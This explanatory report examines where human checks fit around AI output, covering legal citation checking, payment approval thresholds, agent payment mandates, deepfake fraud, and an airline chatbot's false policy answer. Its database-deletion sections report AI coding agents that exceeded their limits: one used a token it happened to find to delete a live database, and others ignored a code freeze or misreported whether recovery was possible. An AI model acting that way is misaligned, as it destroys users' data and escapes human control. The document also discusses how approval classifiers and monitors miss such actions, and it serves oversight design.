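**Does it support the claim?** The brief cites pages 1128 and 1129. Software can open them and compare any quotation word for word. The lawyer must then read enough of the opinion to tell whether the judges decided the point or were only describing one side's argument. According to Liu and colleagues, the decision contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words in a complaint. The citation therefore fails this check, and the lawyer should remove it along with the claim that depends on it. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (2025),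 an Oregon federal judge called it a cover-up when lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law they had cited those cases to support.

**Is it still good law?** Even if the decision had supported the claim, a higher court might have overruled it since 2007, or the legislature might have changed the statute it interpreted. Software called a citator lists later decisions that mention a case and flags those that treat it negatively. The lawyer still has to read the flagged decisions, because a later court may have rejected a part of the ruling that the lawyer isn't relying on.

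**Does it apply here?** This step needs the most legal judgment. Blackwell came from a state court, while the defamation case was in federal court. Federal courts normally follow their own rules on how much detail a complaint needs, so a state requirement might not matter. The lawyer also has to compare the facts of the two cases.

| Question | What software can do | What the lawyer must do |
|---|---|---|
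| Does it exist? | Match the reference, name, court and year | Investigate anything it can't find |
| Does it support the claim? | Find the page and compare quotations | Read the passage in context |
| Is it still good law? | List and flag later decisions | Decide whether they affect this point |
| Does it apply here? | Suggest similarities and differences | Decide whether the rule fits the case |

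Liu and colleagues measured how well AI performs the first two checks. They planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added AI-written descriptions of cases, and gave GPT-5 access to legal databases. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the false citations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test were false. In an ordinary brief with fewer errors, an even smaller share of its warnings would be correct.

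The AI caught 95.2% of misquotations, 83.2% of misrepresented cases and 52.8% of wrong page numbers. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a separate account of the project by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, gives the figure for wrong page numbers as 18.2% and explains that free databases often lack official page numbers. It also reports that the AI caught every nonexistent case and 97.1% of mismatched names.

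A lawyer can use software to find likely errors, but a clean result doesn't replace reading the cases. In a May 2026 case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

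### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Suppose a lawyer spends ten minutes checking each of 20 citations, or three hours and 20 minutes in total. Using AI saves the lawyer time only if it shortens the drafting by more than that.

But this comparison overstates the work AI adds, because a lawyer who drafts without it also has to read the cases. Reading them is extra work only if the lawyer would otherwise have skipped it, which was never acceptable. AI does add work when it produces more citations than the argument needs. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. The simplest remedy is to cut the weaker citations before checking the rest.

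The cost rule also supports looking up every citation, which is the cheapest check. At $300 an hour, a one-minute lookup costs $5. If 6.57% of citations are false and the lookup catches them all, it is worthwhile when a false citation costs more than $76 on average. When the database records a dollar penalty for a US lawyer, the median is $3,000. The lookup would pay for itself even if only 3% of false citations led to a penalty of that size. Reading the cases costs more, and it is harder to estimate how often this prevents a loss. Demir knows of no measurement of how costly a wrong citation is compared with an unnecessary review.

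If a lawyer doesn't check the citations in a filing, the opposing lawyers, court clerks and judge have to, and the opposing client may have to pay for its lawyers' time.

### People who have no lawyer

Self-represented people account for 59% of the US cases in Charlotin's database. They may benefit most from AI because they can't afford a lawyer, but they often don't know that it invents cases. Many also can't check its citations, because some decisions are available only through paid services such as Westlaw.

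SB 574 does little for people who represent themselves, because its citation rule refers to verification by an attorney. California law still requires them to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their claims. A court may have to decide what inquiry is reasonable for someone without access to case law.

Liu and colleagues recommend free public access to court decisions, clear warnings about AI in courts' guides for self-represented people, and automatic screening when someone files a document. CanLII, a free database, covers all Canadian jurisdictions, so a Canadian court can more fairly expect anyone to check that a case exists.

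Screening would work best if it only checked whether cases exist and have the right names, which AI did most reliably. A court shouldn't reject a filing automatically, because free US databases may be missing a real decision. It could list the citations it couldn't find and give the person time to correct them, with a clerk available to look up a case in the paid databases. This would catch many invented cases before the other side had to answer them. The judge would still have to check whether the real cases support the argument, since a self-represented person may not have the training to tell.

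## Payments: setting a value above which a person must approve

Payment rules often require a person's approval only above a set value, unlike California's upcoming requirement that lawyers verify every citation in a filing. Few people would use a payment card that required the same care for every bus fare. EU law on online payments is a useful example because its thresholds are public and some depend on how much fraud a provider has measured.

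The customer approves the payment through a check called strong customer authentication. Customers prove who they are with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (a PIN), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), they must also see the amount and the payee. Their approval produces a code that works only for that amount and payee.

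### The EU's thresholds

A payment provider, such as a bank, may skip authentication for an online payment of up to €30 if the customer's earlier online payments since the last authentication either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Because both limits count only earlier payments, read literally they would let a thief with stolen card details spend up to €130 under the first or €180 under the second before the provider had to require authentication.

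Providers with little fraud may exempt larger payments. A provider divides the value of its fraudulent online payments by the value of all its online payments over 90 days, separately for cards and bank transfers. The lower the rate, the larger the payments it may exempt. Multiplying the highest permitted rate by the value limit gives the expected fraud loss on a payment at the top of each band:

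| Largest exempt payment | Highest card fraud rate | Expected loss | Highest transfer fraud rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents | 0.015% | 1.5 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents | 0.01% | 2.5 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents | 0.005% | 2.5 cents |

If a customer's time is worth €20 an hour, 15 cents is worth 27 seconds, roughly the time it takes to approve a payment on a phone. By the cost rule, authentication is barely worthwhile at that level of fraud, and a $15 check by the bank's staff would make no sense.

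These figures average authenticated and exempt payments together, so they can hide a high fraud rate among exempt payments. Suppose exempt payments make up 20% of a provider's card payments by value and have a fraud rate of 0.45%, while the rest have a rate of 0.05%. The overall rate is 0.13%, which is low enough for the €100 band, but the expected loss on an exempt €100 payment is 45 cents. Providers must record fraud separately for each exemption, so they can see this difference.

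To use the fraud-rate exemption, the provider must also screen each payment for warning signs such as unusual spending, malware or a strange location. If its fraud rate rises above the limit for a band, it must tell the regulator immediately. If the rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, the provider loses the exemption for that band until the rate has been back within the limit for a quarter.

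Utah's agreement with Doctronic has no such rule. A company whose AI agent pays invoices could copy the EU's approach by letting the agent pay up to €250 without a person's approval while its measured error rate stays low, and reducing the limit automatically if the rate rises.

### What the new EU regulation changes

The EU has agreed on a Payment Services Regulation (PSR) that keeps strong authentication. Providers will also have to check that the payee's name matches the account identifier before making a payment, and to offer spending limits and ways to block payments, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*. A provider without robust fraud prevention will have to cover its customers' losses in full. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* adds that providers must monitor instant transfers in real time. Liability for customers'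 losses gives providers a financial reason to count those losses when they decide how much checking is worthwhile.

Member states' ambassadors approved the agreement on 22 April 2026, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) put the likely start in the first half of 2028. The law firm Dudkowiak later expected official publication in the second half of 2026. It expected most of the rules to apply 21 months after the PSR enters into force, and the payee checks after 27 months. If publication comes late in 2026, most of the rules would start to apply in the second half of 2028.

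### Why one threshold isn't enough

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay any invoice of up to €500 without approval. A dishonest supplier can split a €4,000 bill into eight invoices of €500. The agent could also mistakenly overpay 1,000 invoices by €20 each, losing the company €20,000 without any single payment exceeding the limit.

A cumulative limit restricts both kinds of loss because it counts total spending, whatever the size of each payment. But the EU's version resets each time the customer authenticates, so it limits only spending between authentications. A company that wants to cap the agent's total spending also needs a monthly budget.

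A limit per payee restricts how much any one supplier can receive through fraud or error, but each new payee raises the total the agent can spend. If the agent can pay each of ten suppliers €500 a month, it can spend €5,000. Adding an eleventh raises this to €5,500, although nobody has approved a higher total. Dakota, a payments software company, therefore requires an overall ceiling whenever a customer adds a payee to an agent's list. Replacing one payee with another counts as an addition, because the new payee's limit is still unspent.

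Rules for new payees are meant to stop money going to the wrong account. In the EU, customers must authenticate when they create or change a list of trusted payees. The provider may then skip authentication for payments of any amount to anyone on the list. For recurring payments of the same amount to the same payee, only the first needs authentication. These rules make sense if most fraud involves an unfamiliar account, but a company must then treat a change to a supplier's bank details as a new payee.

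None of these limits protects a customer for whom €30 is a lot of money. The low-value exemption applies equally to someone with €20,000 in the bank and someone with €35 to last until payday, although losing €30 could leave the second person without food or make a rent payment fail. A customer could set a lower limit, if the bank allows it. The bank could also ask for approval whenever a payment would take the balance below a set amount.

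### How an AI agent proves its authority

When an AI agent shops for someone, the bank can't assume that a person pressed "buy". In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a shared set of technical rules for such purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* records the user's authority in two signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the firms that handle the payment.

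What the user signs depends on whether they are there when the agent buys:

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | The final order and payment | The conditions the purchase must meet |
| What the user signs | The final mandates | "Open" mandates containing the conditions |
| Who signs the final mandates | The user | The agent, using its own digital key |
| What the recipients check | The signature and the order | Both signatures, and whether the order meets the conditions |

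In the protocol's worked example, a user wants one pair of limited-edition trainers in a women's size 9. The open mandates name the shoe and one merchant, set a maximum of $200 and expire after an hour. The agent finds the shoes for $199 and signs the final mandates itself. If the price were $201, the firms checking the payment mandate should reject it.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* also lets a user limit the total budget, the number and frequency of payments, the payees and the dates. These limits cover most of what a single threshold misses. However, the draft uses units inconsistently, defining the maximum price as a whole number of cents but giving it as 100.50 in one example. Software that read 20,000 cents as $20,000 would raise the user's limit a hundredfold.

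The user must approve the mandates on a screen run by ordinary software, not by a language model. This should prevent the agent from showing one price and getting a signature for another. But AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also allows the company that supplies the agent to sign instead of the user, after the user approves on that company's screen. The merchant and the payment firms then have to trust the company's word that the user approved.

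Software can enforce only conditions that it can compare with the order. One example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but the agent decides what counts as "close" unless the user lists acceptable seats. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the request can require the user to come back and confirm.

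Open mandates also fit poorly with the EU's authentication rules, which require the customer's code to match a specific amount and payee. A mandate for "up to $200" from any of five shops specifies neither. A European bank would probably need to rely on an exemption or another legal basis for the payment.

### Agent payments in 2026, and who pays for mistakes

Google added payments with the user absent in version 0.2 of AP2, which it released when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the donation to 28 April 2026 and reports that a FIDO working group will further develop both AP2 and a related framework, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. AP2's sample programs still use mock payment providers.

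Some agents already pay with ordinary cards, although the number of purchases was still small in November 2026. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that agents can use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup if the customer enables it, while JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents that customers give their card details to. Executives at other large banks doubt their banks can reliably detect such agents.

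AP2 doesn't decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. Its mandates and receipts can show what the user approved and what each company saw, and a card network can compare these with the customer's complaint. The protocol leaves it to others to set the rules for resolving disputes and for storing and retrieving the evidence. Wagner and Mushahwar's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* describes a shopper who asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and gets a pair they would never have chosen. A mandate could prove that the shopper approved any running shoes under $150, but the shopper would still be unhappy with the pair.

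A bank may also lack evidence of what the shopper authorised, even when it can see what the agent spent, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). AP2 only partly solves this, because the bank's side receives the payment mandate, but the merchant and the agent hold the checkout mandate, which contains the details of the goods. AP2's designers acknowledge that automatic retrieval would help, but they haven't specified how it should work.

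American Express has gone further by promising to cover some errors. In October 2026 it published a framework under which it would receive the customer's approved instructions before the agent buys, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The framework had no live integrations at that point, and the protection will come "in the future". Customers would have to try returning the goods first, and claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as "best", so the running-shoe shopper might get nothing.

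### Arup: a person approved every transfer

A signed mandate shows what a person approved, but not whether someone deceived them. In early 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK, asking for a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

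A value threshold wouldn't have helped, because a person had already approved every transfer. Strong authentication wouldn't have helped either, because the right employee meant to send those amounts to those accounts. The employee looked for further evidence before paying, but the fraudsters supplied that too.

Suppose an evidence assistant finds an invoice and an email confirming the supplier's new bank details, and shows the approver that they match. If a fraudster sent both, the match doesn't show that the account belongs to the supplier. An approver who sees only those two documents is unlikely to catch the fraud, however carefully they read them.

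### Calling back, and asking a second person

Confirmation through an independent channel means checking the request by a route that the requester didn't supply. At Arup, the employee could have ended the video call and phoned the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory. For a supplier's new bank details, the phone number should come from records that predate the request, not from the invoice or anything the assistant has just retrieved. Asking the supplier to state the account number is safer than reading it out and asking if it is correct. The method fails if the fraudster has also changed the company's records or taken over the phone number, but that requires a second successful attack.

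The cost rule can help set the value above which to call. Suppose a call costs $10 and catches 80% of frauds. If one in 2,000 payments to established accounts is fraudulent, a call is worthwhile above $25,000. If one in 100 payments to new or changed accounts is fraudulent, a call is worthwhile above $1,250. These figures are invented, but they show why a company should usually set a much lower threshold for new or changed accounts.

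Two-person approval means neither person can make the payment alone. If each would miss 20% of frauds and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss 4%. But if both joined the same fake video call, they could easily make the same mistake, and together they might miss close to 20%. Each may also check less carefully because they expect the other to catch any problems. The second person should therefore make the independent call, not just reread the first person's file.

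Companies need to revisit this rule when an AI agent starts preparing payments. Wagner and Mushahwar advise checking whether approval thresholds and separation of duties account for payments initiated by software. If an agent replaces the employee who prepared payments and a manager still approves them, the records will show two steps, but only one person will have checked each payment. A company that wants two people to approve its large payments shouldn't count the agent as one of them.

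## A deleted company database: actions that cannot be undone

Software can check a payment against a limit before any money moves, but a command to delete a database has no amount to check, and whoever runs it may not know what it will destroy. In April 2026 an AI agent that nobody had asked to delete anything ran such a command on the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers.

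### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a long post on X. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is still the fullest account. The company used a coding tool called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and a cloud provider called Railway hosted its systems. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April, a Friday. According to Crane:

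1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail didn't match what the system expected.
3. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files.
4. To do so it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
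5. It sent Railway a single delete command. The volume held the live database, and Railway deleted it without asking for confirmation.
6. PocketOS's recent backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it. The newest one left was three months old.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

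The data turned out to be recoverable. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that Railway keeps separate off-site disaster copies, and that the ordinary backups had only looked unavailable in its dashboard. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the restoration took about an hour. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible. Railway told Chandler (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026) that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the ticket. Some summaries, including OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, still list significant data loss.

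Railway has confirmed the delete command, the token on the user's machine and the token's access to the whole account. Crane is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the nine-second figure. He is also the only source for the agent's instructions and its widely quoted "confession", a list of the rules it had broken that it wrote when Crane asked for an explanation. A language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match what caused its earlier output, so the confession is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume.

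Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have published its own account. About six weeks later, Cursor added a mode in which an AI classifier reviews riskier actions and can ask for human input, according to Code Pipelines' *Cursor Adds Auto-Review Run Mode* (2026).

### Watching an agent and approving its actions

Reports disagree on whether a person was in the loop. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing about it. SecureWorld says there was "no human in the loop."

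Both could be right, because the phrase can mean either watching an agent or having to approve its commands. Someone who is watching can interrupt the agent only if they read and understand a command before it takes effect, while someone who has to approve the command can take as long as they need. Nobody had to approve the PocketOS deletion. Crane's post doesn't mention whether he was watching, but even if he was, stopping the agent after it had sent the command wouldn't have brought the volume back.

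Watching an agent helps more when the damage builds up gradually. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, someone who stopped it after ten seconds would have saved about 90% of them.

### Replit's code freeze

In a similar case in July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the system was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system. The agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Evidently, the agent could still change the database during the freeze.

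The PocketOS rule that Crane's agent quoted prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, but the agent sent its delete command to Railway, so the rule didn't literally apply. Lemkin's freeze covered every kind of change, and Replit's agent still deleted the database. Better wording might have helped PocketOS, but the Replit case suggests that a company shouldn't rely on it. These incidents can't show how often such instructions work, because nobody reports the deletions that an agent didn't attempt.

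In both cases, the first information about recovery was also wrong. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself. Railway's dashboard made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, so PocketOS restored its three-month-old copy and started rebuilding the missing bookings by hand. A prompt, correct answer from Railway would have made this work unnecessary. After a deletion, a company should check with whoever runs the storage rather than rely on the agent's description of the damage.

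### Four places for a safeguard

PocketOS had already given the model an instruction, but it didn't prevent the deletion. An instruction is easy to write and probably reduces the number of dangerous attempts, but the model can still produce a command that violates it.

Cursor could ask the user for approval before the agent sends a command, or Railway could ask before it runs the deletion. Either prompt would have prevented the deletion if Crane had realised what he was being asked to approve. But the command identified the volume only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", so a prompt that repeated the command wouldn't have shown that the volume was live. Someone who knew the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. Crane wants users to type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. An agent could type the name itself, so the confirmation should use a channel the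 agent can't reach.

Software that restricts an agent can also fail. Crane cites a bug from December 2025 in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from making changes until the user approves them. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

A permission limit on the token would have made Railway refuse the command, whatever the agent was trying to do. Crane says that every token gave full access, but Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens restricted to one project or environment, while admitting that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Even a restricted token might not have prevented the deletion. Crane had created his to manage domains, presumably including those of the live service, so a token limited to the live environment could still have deleted the live volume. PocketOS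 needed a token that could only change domains. Abdelwahab describes such narrow permissions only for third-party apps acting on a user's behalf.

A delay in the infrastructure would have let Crane undo the deletion. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but the older route the agent used deleted it immediately. People could make the same mistake. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer used the same command to try to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleted the wrong one, as they explained in the support forum post *PostgresSQL Volume lost*. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

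Railway has since extended the delay to every route and to the backups. With that delay in place, the PocketOS deletion might still have taken the service offline, but Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes, could have reversed it almost at once. The delay is less useful if nobody notices the deletion before it ends. If data is deleted on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours end on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen.

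Permission limits and delays are the stronger safeguards because they still work when the model makes a mistake and the user isn't paying attention. The developer Alexey Grigorev reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, after a Claude Code agent deleted the database of his course platform, DataTalks.Club, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon Web Services, which hosted the data, restored it within 24 hours. Chandler reports that Grigorev then added more backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, none of which affected the agent. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

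### Classifying actions

A company can decide in advance which actions an agent may take alone by asking whether each action can be undone, how much it affects, and whether the agent has confirmed what it is acting on.

Whether an action can be undone depends on how the agent performs it. Deleting a Railway volume through the dashboard was reversible, but as far as customers knew, deleting it through the other route was permanent. The time and cost of recovery also matter. PocketOS got its data back, but the rental firms had already spent a Saturday without their bookings.

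Repeated actions should be counted together when measuring the size of the effect, just as payment limits count total spending. An agent could be required to stop after a set number of deletions, because deleting 48,000 files is serious even though deleting one may be trivial.

Confirming the target would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists several reasons an agent may take a dangerous action, and two fit Crane's account. The agent may go beyond what the user wanted, for instance by using a credential it happens to find, or it may mistake a shared resource for a test one. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Software should confirm a target by looking it up in the system that stores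 it. Railway's records could have shown which environment the volume belonged to and which service was using it.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Who is affected? | What to confirm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a draft | Yes, if the software keeps deleted files | Usually one person | The file is the intended draft and isn't shared | The agent |
| Email all customers | No, once the emails arrive | Every customer | The final text and the recipient list | A person, before sending |
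| Drop a production table | Only from a suitable backup | Everyone who uses the service | The environment, the table, what depends on it, and a tested backup | A person with authority over the database |

An agent can delete a draft without approval if the draft stays in a recycle bin for 30 days. If the software would delete it permanently and no other copy exists, the agent should move it to a folder for deletion instead. The user can still recover the draft from that folder, so the agent doesn't need to ask for approval.

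A company can't recall an email to all its customers once they have received it, although it can send a correction. The person approving the email should see the exact message and the number of recipients, since "email the customers affected by the outage" might mean 40 people or 40,000. Holding the emails for 15 minutes would give the company a last chance to cancel. Sending them to 50 customers first would reveal a broken link or a wrong name before everyone else saw it.

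Dropping a production table deletes its records from the live database. Railway's 48-hour delay doesn't cover this, because the command runs inside the database and leaves the volume in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for help after deleting a group of tables this way. Someone replied on the forum that Railway could do nothing unless the user had made or enabled backups.

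How much data a company can recover also depends on the type of backup. If a company takes a snapshot at midnight and an agent drops a table at 3 p.m., restoring the snapshot loses 15 hours of changes. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which keeps a continuous record of changes and could restore the database to 2:59 p.m. The person approving the command should know which type is running and when someone last tested it. It is safer to rename the table first, wait a week to see whether anything stops working, and then drop it.

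### What users catch when they approve every action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. People who see many of these prompts may stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

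A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most commands are safe. When Claude presented plans for whole tasks, users rejected 39% of them. This suggests people pay more attention to a few larger decisions, though they may also reject a plan because they want something built differently.

Anthropic's experiment gives better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer with a live database, so refusal rates might be higher in ordinary work. But the decline within sessions is consistent with approval fatigue and with the automation bias that experiments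 found in doctors.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses an AI classifier to check actions and blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%). A tired user who is asked to approve every command therefore adds very little to the automated check. The experiment doesn't show how many of the commands the classifier allows would be caught by people who saw only a few prompts a day.

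Anthropic sells the product, and its earlier tests were less favourable. The version of auto mode tested then missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

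### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

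Claude classified each call from its context and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. A person could also be involved without approving the action, an ambiguity also present in the reports on PocketOS. The researchers couldn't separate real work from tests, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the 0.8% may not apply to an agent that handles customer emails.

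It still suggests that users would see few prompts if only irreversible actions needed approval. If an agent takes 500 actions and a user spends ten seconds approving each one, the approvals take 83 minutes. At a rate of 0.8%, about four of those actions would be irreversible, so the user could spend two minutes on each and finish in eight minutes.

Anthropic argues against rules that require approval of every action, because experienced users supervise agents differently. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. But they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works well for code edits, which developers can usually reverse. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, so Anthropic's argument doesn't apply to irreversible actions.

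### Fewer prompts, with better information

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by risk and reversibility. An agent can take low-risk, reversible actions alone. It notifies a person when it takes medium-risk actions, and it waits for approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person leads to "rubber-stamp approvals". But its baseline requires a reviewer even for low-risk changes to data. For a coding agent that makes hundreds of small edits, that requirement would bring back most of the unnecessary prompts, so the three-tier version is better for reversible edits.

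AWS also recommends that fixed rules, not a language model alone, decide which actions need approval, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead the model checking it. Anthropic reduces this risk by not showing its classifier the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. Fixed rules work well for known commands, such as deleting a volume, which can always require approval. They are less useful for a vague request such as "clean up old branches", which requires judging what the user meant. A company can use rules for the commands it knows are dangerous and a classifier for the rest.

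The reviewer also needs enough information to decide. AWS suggests showing the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. At PocketOS, the agent would probably have described a harmless fix in staging. A useful approval prompt would also have shown, from Railway's records, that the volume belonged to the live environment, that the customer database was using it, and that deleting it would delete the recent backups.

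Users can undo much of this work by granting permanent approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve certain commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. AWS advises limiting each permanent approval to a specific command or resource, and excluding high-risk actions or asking again at regular intervals. If a reviewer doesn't respond in time, the request should go to someone else or the system should block the action, so that a delete command never runs without review.

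## Air Canada's bereavement fare: exceptions to a written policy

Software can recognise a delete command, so a company can require approval for every deletion. Recognising when a customer deserves an exception to a written policy is much harder. An assistant can quote the policy correctly, with high confidence, and still give an answer that a sensible employee would not. The dispute between Jake Moffatt and Air Canada began with a simpler mistake by the airline's chatbot, which got the policy wrong.

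### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the chatbot's answer that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out requests made after travel.

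Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply, so talking to a person didn't expose the mistake. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page.

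Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that the airline carelessly gave them inaccurate information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In Rivers's view, this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

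The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust one page more than another, or check one against the other. The airline's defence based on its terms failed because it didn't supply a copy of those terms.

He awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Human decision-makers also make mistakes that software would catch. He made two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88 on his own figures.

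Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have searched for the policy or displayed an answer that an employee wrote in advance. Either way, comparing the answer with the page it linked to would have exposed the contradiction. If an employee wrote the answer, one check before publication would have protected every customer who saw it. If that check costs $15 and always catches a mistake, it is worthwhile when the chance of an $812 mistake is more than 1.8%, even if only one customer relies on the answer.

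### Three different failures

Rivers compensated Moffatt for a wrong statement and didn't order the airline to make an exception to its policy. An assistant that reads the policy correctly can still fail in two other ways:

| Failure | Example | Would checking against the policy catch it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating the policy | The assistant wrongly says that customers can claim after travelling | Yes | Correct the answer before the customer sees it |
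| Granting an exception without authority | The assistant states the rule correctly, then refunds the customer anyway | Yes, if software checks the refund as well as the text | Block the refund and pass the request to someone who can approve it |
| Refusing an exception that a sensible employee would grant | A customer boards a plane an hour after hearing that her mother is dying, asks for the reduced fare on landing, and gets a refusal | No | Let someone with authority consider the request |

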